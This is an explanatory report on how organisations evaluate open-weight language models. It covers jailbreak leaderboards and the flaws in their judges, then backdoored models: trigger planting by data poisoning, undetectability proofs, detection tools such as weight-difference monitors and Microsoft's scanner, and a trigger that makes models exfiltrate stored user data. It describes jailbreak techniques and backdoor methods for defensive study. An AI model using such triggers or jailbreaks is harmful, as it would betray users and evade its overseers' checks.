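The results don't directly contradict each other, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, not with the two that F5 placed far above it, and the tests used different attacks. But a buyer would probably shortlist GLM-5.2 after reading only CAISI's report and drop it after reading only F5's.

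CAISI's report is more useful because it gives the results separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software but had prompts that didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A helpdesk would care most about hijacking, since its model reads emails written by customers. CAISI ran an 8-bit version downloaded from Hugging Face and warned that online services might give different results.

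F5's own scores can also differ from each other. Its second score measures how well a model holds up as an agent during long attacks, and Qwen3.5-122B scored 89.81 on that but 31 on the first. F5 treats the two as complementary and sensibly advises readers to consider them separately, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the model.

Scores from different dates aren't comparable. In February 2025, Microsoft's Phi4-14B scored 94.25 on an early version of F5's first index, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Claude Sonnet 5 led the same index in July 2026 with 93.08. F5 says that its library of attacks grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, so the two models were tested on different sets of prompts. Phi4-14B's higher score therefore doesn't mean that the older, smaller model is harder to attack.

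### How precise a score can be

A test with 200 hostile prompts gives only a rough estimate. If a model fails 10 of them, its measured failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9%. If it fails none, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. A tester would need about 1,800 prompts to measure a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point.

Small gaps between scores in a ranking may be due to chance. Suppose one model fails 10 of 200 prompts and another fails 18. The first would score 95 and the second 91, and several other models might rank between them. Yet if the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

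Results for one kind of attack are even less precise. If the 200 prompts cover ten kinds of attack equally, each kind gets 20, and a model that passes all 20 could still fail about 14% of attacks of that kind.

A test that asks each question once also understates what a persistent user can get. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one in *K* independent attempts is:

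1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2-7B with 50 harmful requests and no jailbreak. The model gave no harmful answers in their main test, but when they sampled 100 answers per request, the Qwen3 judge flagged at least one as harmful for half of the requests.

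Part of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. Some replies in the experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Repeated attempts are still worth testing, as CAISI advises, but someone has to read the replies the judge flags.

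Longer conversations have a similar effect. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open models. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. A customer can keep writing to a helpdesk, so a score based on single messages probably makes a model look safer than it is.

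### When judges disagree

The choice of judge can matter more than the number of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three open models and reported how often each judge rated an attack successful. The table gives the average for three of the attacks and for all eight.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
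| Wrapping the request in a science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Using persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most effective attack according to the phrase list and the least effective according to Qwen3. Of 50 final replies the researchers checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies gave no harmful information, but the phrase list counted them as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

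No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier found far more successful translation attacks than Qwen3 did, but none among the science-fiction stories. Some of this disagreement may come from how each procedure chose among several replies to the same request. Without human labels for the replies, the figures can't show which judge was right.

Changing the judge can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that measured a jailbreak's success rate with two judges. The rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which made Sonnet look safer instead.

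*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used safety judges with human raters. The researchers attacked four open models in five ways and collected human ratings for 6,642 replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. Attacks that generate many replies and keep the one a judge rates most harmful were especially likely to exploit the judge's mistakes.

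The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. A judge that does badly on the remaining replies could still be right about most of an ordinary test. But a model's rank depends on the difficult replies, because every judge can recognise a plain refusal.

Using several judges shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the verdicts of different judges were only moderately correlated, so it reported results under more than one. A team with 200 replies can do better by reading every reply that any judge flags and a sample of the rest.

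### High scores for models that can do little

AQtive Guard's *Model & MCP Risk Rankings* scores models for jailbreaks, misuse, toxicity, security and robustness. DialoGPT-small, a small and long outdated chatbot from Microsoft, ranks first with 79. GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model, has 78. The one-point gap could easily be chance, but it is odd that their scores are so close.

Further down, two models with "tiny-random" in their names score 73, ahead of GPT-4o-mini with 72. Developers use models like these, with random weights, to check that their software runs. Their output is gibberish. If someone asks such a model how to make a weapon, the reply contains no instructions, and a judge that looks for harmful content will pass it. (A judge that looks for refusal phrases would probably fail it, so the ranking must rely at least partly on something else.)

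High scores for models with random weights are right in a narrow sense, because a model that can't write coherently can't write anything dangerous. But AQtive Guard describes high-scoring models as better at "maintaining correct, safe, and aligned behavior under pressure", and a model with random weights isn't correct about anything. Such a model is easy to recognize as useless. It is harder to judge a model that works tolerably but owes part of its score to failing at difficult requests, because the score doesn't show how much comes from skill at refusing.

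F5's agent ranking may have the same problem. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 91.04, the highest of the three Qwen3.5 models in the top ten. F5 also reports these models' average scores on ordinary tasks, which ranged from 16.0% to 29.3%. A model that can't complete a long task may also be unable to complete an attacker's task.

F5 publishes a score for ordinary tasks beside the safety score, which makes this easier to spot. It would also help to publish the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that a model answers, which Han and Takahashi measured.

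### How weights change the order

Suppose the team is comparing Heron-8B-Instruct with Egret-8B, an invented model from another company. The table shows invented scores for each model in RiskRubric's categories and the totals under the old and new weights, again assuming a plain weighted average.

| | Heron-8B-Instruct | Egret-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 70 | 85 |
| Reliability | 90 | 80 |
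| Security | 90 | 80 |
| Privacy | 85 | 80 |
| Safety | 75 | 85 |
| Reputation | 80 | 80 |
| Excessive agency | 70 | 85 |
| **Total, 2025 weights** | **83.3** | **81.5** |
| **Total, version 2 weights** | **80.4** | **82.4** |

Heron scores higher with the 2025 weights and Egret scores higher with the new ones, although neither model has changed. Most of the shift comes from excessive agency, which had no weight before. If the team's model only drafts text and a person sends it, the team could reasonably leave that category out. Heron would then lead again, by 82.4 to 81.9, with the other new weights scaled up to make up for its share.

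No single set of weights is correct for every buyer. Catteddu says version 2 will adjust the weights to the type of system, which should help, but a helpdesk and a coding assistant may use the same type of system and face quite different risks. The category scores are more useful than the total, and a lead of half a point is too small to matter.

### Why people use the scores anyway

RiskRubric's founders started it because companies were already choosing models, often with less evidence than its grades provide. Sima describes security teams that held up approvals because they had no way to tell whether they could trust a model. Reavis says developers are tempted to take whatever is most popular or powerful. According to ReversingLabs, Gal Moyal of Noma Security argues that RiskRubric replaces subjective worries with grades that teams can compare.

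Even a noisy test is better evidence about behaviour than a download count. When one organisation runs many models through the same test, the results are easier to compare than the figures developers choose to publish about their own models. But calling the scores "objective" goes too far, because they depend so much on the judge and the weights.

Bad results also tend to be more informative than good ones. The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every field tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and put the likely cost above $14,000. FAR.AI says this doesn't certify either model as secure, since it tried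 only certain attacks. No test of this kind can rule out a hidden trigger.

The same reasoning applies to a low score in a ranking, except that a low average may partly result from the judge's errors, while anyone can confirm a working jailbreak by reading what the model wrote. F5's score of 46.58 for GLM-5.2 is a good reason to ask to see the failures before dropping the model.

Buyers can also use the category scores without the total. Hugging Face suggests filtering by privacy for healthcare and by reliability for applications that need consistent answers. In Reavis's example, a team building a customer chatbot might respond to a poor prompt injection result by adding stricter checks on what customers type. The team can use a low score to decide which protection to add, without having to reject the model.

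The helpdesk team's main difficulty is that a ranking might include Heron-8B-Instruct but almost certainly not the hobbyist's fine-tune or the stranger's GGUF copy, which may behave differently from the original. Anyone can suggest a model for RiskRubric to evaluate, but the team would probably get an answer sooner by sending a few hundred hostile prompts to its own copy.

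## Hidden triggers: what theory and detection experiments show

Suppose the hobbyist trained Heron-8B-Helpdesk to answer with abuse only when a customer's message contains a certain phrase. The team could scan the file, compare its template with Northlake's and send the model thousands of hostile prompts without finding anything wrong if none of them contained the phrase.

An attacker can choose a trigger that testers almost never type by chance, so the backdoored model can score the same as a clean one.

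Further training may not remove the trigger either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), training against hostile prompts sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to reveal it.

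### Searching for the trigger

A tester could try every possible phrase. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 prompts a second.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | About 31,700 years |

These times assume one prompt per string. A trigger that switches off refusals has no visible effect on a harmless question, so the tester has to try each string with several requests. With 150 requests per string, testing all single tokens would take about four hours, and testing all three-token strings would take nearly five million years. The trigger could also be a topic or a writing style rather than a fixed string.

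Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a model, so a tester may not need to find the whole trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and then tried parts of it. A single token set off the smallest model about half the time, and a model of Heron's size often responded to three or more of the tokens. Another model family was harder to set off with fragments, so a tester can't rely on partial triggers.

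In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that a tester has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but knows nothing about the trigger. For each model, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The ranking identified the real trigger wherever it worked well. Because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, their result shows that a tester could recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that a tester would think of trying it.

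Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to search for an effective prompt found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger. Some of the tampered models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general. The helpdesk team could check for this by comparing how easily its copy and Heron-8B-Instruct can be jailbroken.

A public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street suggests how hard hidden triggers are to find. According to zxsimon, a contestant who wrote *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organizers planted triggers in three models with 671 billion weights each and gave contestants the complete weights. zxsimon had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, but this didn't work.

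### What the 2022 theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a better test could always find the tampering. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing a few details.

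The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The paper proves three main results about such backdoors.

| Kind of model | What the tester may examine | What the proof assumes |
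|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) |
| A network with one hidden layer of random cosine features | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are infeasible |
| A network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | All the weights and the training data | Finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data, known as sparse PCA, is infeasible |

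The result that applies to any classifier uses digital signatures, which Northlake could also use to sign its releases. The tampered classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which only the key holder can make. A tester could try inputs for centuries without finding one that the original and tampered classifiers treat differently. Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, because the researchers didn't try to hide it.

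For the one-layer networks, the dishonest trainer runs the standard training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof shows that anyone with an efficient test for the tampering could use it to solve the lattice or sparse PCA problem. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve, but nobody has proved it.

None of this proves that Heron-8B could hide a trigger from someone who has its weights. A language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them, while the theorem's random features stay fixed once drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the one-layer results as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The result that applies to any classifier is more relevant to a model behind an online service, where customers see only the replies, and good answers to any number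 of questions don't prove that the model is clean.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness of the cosine network, which is that someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the key holder's do. The paper's theorem covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and frozen and the other layers meet strict conditions. It also concerns a different fault, in which the key holder can make two very different inputs look almost identical to the model.

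Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a similar result for image classifiers that have already been trained normally. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but it requires even an honest trainer to scramble the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

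### A limit on the attacker

In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants a trigger by adding examples to a model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a set of examples can teach a model to recognize the trigger, a similar set can teach a tester's model to recognize it too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to learn.

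Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules. With the easier rule, the attacker's models classified new inputs correctly 86–94% of the time, and the tester's models 85–93%. With a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

The tester needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and the helpdesk team has none. Kaneko showed that an existing search tool could supply good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight pieces of text. But the search required the exact bad reply to look for, which the team wouldn't know. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

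### How few documents are enough

Someone other than the publisher can plant a trigger. Companies train base models on text from the public web, so Northlake could collect a poisoned page without knowing it.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

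At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of those, or 0.00016%. Although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, the trigger worked just as well in them.

After the trigger phrase, the model wrote gibberish. The researchers chose this simple behaviour because they could measure it without further training. A helpdesk would notice gibberish quickly, and an attack more useful to the attacker, such as leaking customer data when triggered, might take many more documents.

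In a smaller experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined how well the attack worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If the hobbyist's data contained enough poisoned examples, adding more ordinary support tickets would probably not weaken their effect.

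The study didn't test whether a trigger planted in a base model survives the training that turns it into an assistant. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The models were also small by current standards. The study gives good reason to think that large training sets offer little protection, but 250 documents may not be enough to plant a harmful trigger in a finished assistant.

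### Comparing a model with its base

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents a method for detecting triggers added by fine-tuning. It needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base, but no training data and no guess about the trigger. To use it on Heron-8B-Helpdesk, the team would have to know the model's base or identify it with the descent tests.

The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

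ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The software then finds the 40 directions in each layer in which fine-tuning changed the model most. As the model processes ordinary messages, the software records how closely the model's internal signals align with each direction. It flags a later message if this alignment falls outside the range recorded so far.

The false alarm rate falls as the software processes more messages. Among *n* ordinary messages, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. If Heron-8B has 32 layers, *t* is 1,280, and it would take 256,000 messages to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The team could use public conversations for most of these.

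Zhong and Raghunathan tried nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the software flagged 93% to 100% of conversations that contained the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. The software wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations, which would mean 8 to 28 false alarms a day for a helpdesk that receives 4,000 messages daily.

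The method can flag a trigger during use but can't certify a model beforehand, because there is nothing to flag until someone types the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried it on the fine-tuned weights alone, without the base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

The base model also has to be clean. Comparing Heron-8B-Helpdesk with Heron-8B-Instruct could expose a trigger that the hobbyist added, but a trigger already in Northlake's model would largely cancel out in the subtraction. Comparing Heron-8B-Helpdesk with the original Heron-8B would cover Northlake's fine-tuning as well. Neither comparison would reveal a trigger that came from the web text used to train Heron-8B.

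### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, examines a model before anyone deploys it. It needs the model's files, but no base model and no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples used to plant a trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings, because some of the outputs may contain pieces of the poisoned training data. It then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts.

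A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model gives it little attention weight while processing the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become more predictable, and its reply differs from the one it gives without the trigger. The scanner combines these signs into a score and ranks the fragments by it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could still be about 20%.

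Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply. It is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and it may miss some types of trigger.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) independently tested the released scanner on a public model with a known trigger, and the scanner ranked the right phrase first. The paper also tested it on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on certain tasks, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and their typical score was slightly lower than that of clean models. However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained pieces of the biased content, so a person reading the output might have become suspicious.

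Memorization may help less when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the misbehavior. The experiment tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner with simpler sampling, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better.

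Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the tester already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary cases, but those cases covered only two models, both with well under a billion weights. It was less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it.

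### Triggers in published models

Nearly all the evidence about triggers in weights comes from models that researchers tampered with themselves. Some of these models are public, including Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless trigger during its original training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Researchers can use the model to study a trigger that has been there from the start.

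The attacks found on the Hub have used other methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the malicious models JFrog and ReversingLabs reported contained ordinary code, not learned behaviour. The models found in November 2026 had altered chat templates. None of these cases shows an attacker using a trigger in the weights against real users.

This is only slightly reassuring, because the Hub's file scanners don't look for learned triggers, and a victim who saw one abusive reply would probably blame an ordinary fault. Attackers may also have had little reason to plant triggers while hiding code in a file or template was easier.

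Zhong and Raghunathan used a million conversations to examine three popular families of published models (OLMo, Qwen and Llama). They found signs of what each developer had emphasized in fine-tuning, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen also had a few directions connected with Chinese political writing. These are traces of ordinary training choices, not hidden triggers, and the method could reveal only behaviour that appeared in those conversations.

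### What a buyer can do

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The proof is weaker for language models, but their users are in a similar position in practice, because no available test can show that a model has no trigger.

The helpdesk team can reduce the number of people it has to trust. If it uses Heron-8B-Helpdesk-GGUF, it relies on Northlake, the hobbyist, the stranger who quantized the model, and everyone who supplied their training data. If it instead downloads Heron-8B-Instruct from Northlake, fine-tunes it on its own tickets and quantizes the result itself, it no longer has to trust the hobbyist or the stranger. Northlake could still have collected poisoned text without noticing, but it has a reputation to lose and can warn its users if someone finds a problem.

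Knowing the lineage also lets the team use Zhong and Raghunathan's method and respond if researchers report a trigger in one of the model's ancestors.

The team has the most control over what the model is allowed to do. In one experiment in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, researchers trained three models to send out a user's stored information when the conversation turned to certain subjects. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but the attack needed software that let the model read stored user data and send requests to an outside server.

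A helpdesk model that only drafts replies doesn't need access to the internet or other customers' records. If it can access only the ticket it is answering, a hidden trigger couldn't make it send customer data to an attacker's server, even if the team never finds the trigger. The model could still write an abusive or misleading draft, but an employee who reads each draft before sending it could stop it from going out.

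## How developers choose, and a shortlist worked through

Engineers who pick models from the Hub tend to start with popular ones. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had each published between four and 2,500 models on the Hub. Almost all said that popularity mattered, and most took a high download count as a sign that other people trusted the model.

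The interviewees described similar steps. They first decided whether an existing model could do the job within their limits on size, speed and licence. They then chose a few candidates, fine-tuned and tested them, and deployed the best.

Their main complaint was poor information. Ten of the 12 mentioned missing details, and nine said a model's performance often fell short of its publisher's claims. Only three raised security or privacy. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the attacks of 2025 and 2026, so security may rank higher now.

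A later survey suggests that developers do consider security, at least when asked about it. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners code that loaded a PyTorch model without the setting that restricts what a pickle file can run, and 28 said they were worried about malicious code. The survey listed security among several reasons to choose from, which probably raised that number, and the other 25 still didn't choose it.

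*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), a newer interview study of eight computer science researchers, found that they relied on other people more than on rankings. Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on their own trials. All eight distrusted public rankings. The paper says all eight still used them as a rough guide, but its own tally records only three who used them to narrow a search.

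A colleague who has used a model for months can say whether it writes well, but probably hasn't inspected its files. Several of the researchers also waited for other people to try a new model first, which helps only if some of those people look for problems and report them.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 said it was hard to find third-party models they could trust. The University of Virginia's guide for beginners, *Choosing a Hugging Face Model*, tells readers to consider the task, language, licence, downloads, size and model card, but has no step for checking file formats, scan results or the publisher's identity.

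### What their code shows

Developers' code is more direct evidence of what they do. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hub models that Protect AI had flagged as vulnerable. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

One of these models classifies text as positive or negative. Its name appeared in 594 places. Others had made 24 fine-tunes from it, only four of which had moved to safetensors. One software project used the model in a plug-in and then published the result as a ready-to-run package, so people could install the software without knowing it used a flagged model.

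The researchers analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers load such models. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder, traced where the code passed it, and looked for patterns that recurred across projects. Some developers passed the name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, passed it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only under certain conditions.

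None of the recurring patterns checked the publisher's identity or a file's hash. The conditions served practical purposes, such as checking whether the model had already been downloaded. The researchers also compared 554 loading steps with the specific warnings about the models, and in 553 the code was open to the weakness described in the warning.

These figures measure exposure, not exploits. The researchers didn't run the code, and some of it may never load the model it refers to. The flagged model with the most references, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A flag also doesn't mean a model is malicious, since most scanner alarms are false.

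Even the count of 553 loading steps may overstate the danger. Some steps count as unprotected because the developer didn't set Transformers to require safetensors, but Transformers uses a safetensors file anyway if there is one. The search for common patterns could also have missed hash checks that only a few projects used or that were in a separate deployment script.

Still, the study gives good reason to think that warnings on the Hub often don't reach developers. A developer who copies a model's name from a tutorial may never open its page. An organisation can check models centrally and let its software load only approved copies, so that it doesn't rely on each developer to notice a warning.

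### Known publishers or an open search

An organisation could approve models only from a short list of known publishers, or let staff search the whole Hub and rely on scanners to remove dangerous files.

A publisher list is easy to apply. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, the Hub's Models page can show one author's models and filter them by task, size and licence. Each publisher needs only one investigation. A list would also have excluded the fake Privacy Filter and the five models with tampered templates, because they came from unknown accounts.

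The best argument for an approved list is that inspection can't replace trust in the developer. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that neither a user's own review nor an independent audit can establish that a model is trustworthy, even when its developer releases the weights, training data and training software. The paper also warns that government approval can inspire more trust than it deserves, which is a risk with any approved list.

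The drawback of a list is that it excludes good models from unknown people. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 fine-tunes from four model families. The best of the rarely downloaded fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B solved 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems and cost no more to run than the popular version, which solved 83.2%.

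The gains across a mixture of tasks were mostly smaller, at 0.8 and 1.6 points for the two Qwen families, 3.4 for Llama and 14.0 for Mistral. The smallest could be luck, since the researchers picked the best of hundreds of models using 2,500 questions. Some fine-tunes may also have trained on the test questions, and the study didn't measure safety. But the larger gains are hard to dismiss, and they support searching more widely.

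Developers can also test hundreds of models with relatively few questions. Asking 500 models 2,500 questions each would require 1.25 million replies. Kahana and colleagues reduced this to an average of 50 questions per model, or 25,000 replies. They asked every model the same few questions, kept the best 100, and then asked the remaining models more questions, dropping the worst in each round. On average, the model they chose ranked between second and fourth in its family.

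Developers who search all of Hugging Face, rather than a list of trusted publishers, lose the protection of knowing who made a model. Scanners look for dangerous code, so they can't replace a publisher that has a reputation to protect and can warn users about a fault. Staff would also have to deal with many false alarms from the scanners. A publisher list has gaps too, because an attacker may take over a trusted account or register its name after the owner deletes it.

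An open search makes sense for a researcher who runs a model on an isolated computer with public data. For an organisation with confidential records, a publisher list is the better default. The organisation may get some of the benefits of a specialised model by fine-tuning a known publisher's model on its own data. Little research exists to settle which approach is better because, according to *HugSelect* (2026), most studies of model selection compare small sets of models.

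### A hospital's shortlist

Suppose a hospital wants a model with about 8 billion weights to summarize doctors' notes on its own machines. The hospital will keep the notes inside its own network, and a doctor will read each summary alongside the original note.

The table shows how the hospital narrows all the models on the Hub down to one. Only the first number is a real count, from late October 2026. The others are illustrative, because the Hub's totals for this combination of filters aren't available. The costs assume $100 an hour for staff time and $2 an hour for a GPU.

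| Step | Models left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Hub | 3,192,960 | None |
| Task and size | 100,000 | $25 |
| Licence | 40,000 | $100 |
| Publisher identity | 600 | $500 |
| Declared lineage | 300 | $100 |
| File format and no custom code | 260 | $100 |
| Scanner results | 250 | $100 |
| Published scores | 12 | $400 |
| Hospital's own tests | 3 | $5,040 |
| Expert review | 1 | $4,800 |

The total is $11,165, of which 88% goes on the last 12 models.

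**Task and size.** In June 2025, Hugging Face added filters for task and number of weights (which it calls parameters) to the Models page, according to its *New Model Filtering Options on the Hub* (2025). The hospital selects text generation and 6 to 12 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 12 billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Hardware* (2026) describes a newer filter that shows only models that fit a particular chip.

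The task filter can drop good models because the labels are unreliable. It also lets through broken and malicious models, since anyone can add the right label. Tags that publishers make up are even less complete than the task labels, and a search for the tag "llm" found only 1,951 models.

The filters don't show whether a model can handle long notes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends considering context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The hospital checks this later, when it has fewer models to read about.

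**Licence.** A lawyer spends an hour deciding which licences the hospital can accept. The University of Oxford's staff checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, notes that some licences forbid particular industries or uses, so the lawyer looks for restrictions on healthcare. The filter drops a good model from a university that would have given permission but left the licence field blank. It also passes a fine-tune labelled Apache 2.0 whose parent model has a stricter licence.

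**Publisher identity.** The hospital keeps only models from organisations that Hugging Face has verified. In this example there are 60, and staff spend five minutes on each. Following Oxford's checklist, they compare the organisation's website with its Hub account, look at its earlier models and search for it elsewhere.

Accepting models only from verified organisations is the filter most likely to remove the best model. In the data that Jiang and colleagues collected, only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) were verified. That share may have changed, but the filter still excludes every individual, including a doctor who has made an excellent fine-tune for hospital notes.

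A verified badge shows that an organisation controls a web domain, not that its models are safe. Jiang and colleagues found that any member with permission to change files could alter any of the organisation's models. An attacker who stole one such member's login could therefore publish a malicious model under the organisation's verified name.

**Declared lineage.** The hospital keeps a model if its page lists a parent model that the hospital can trace, or if the publisher documents training it from scratch. This rule excludes some good models whose publishers left that field blank, and the hospital can't yet tell whether the listed parents are correct.

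The hospital accepts only safetensors weights and rejects repositories that need their own Python code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that more developers were adopting the format, often through Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. But most developers ignored the tool's requests to add a converted file, so the hospital could reject a good model just because its publisher never replied. It could also reject a good model because its design needs custom code.

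A model with a hidden trigger in its weights passes this step. The fake Privacy Filter would pass too if the hospital checked only the weights, so the hospital also rejects any repository that tells users to run a script.

**Scanner results.** The hospital reads the Hub's labels and drops the ten models with warnings, though most of them are probably harmless. A clean label can also be wrong. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle under several file names. PickleScan recognized it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in `.json` or `.keras`. The hospital will run its own scan on the files it downloads, as Oxford recommends.

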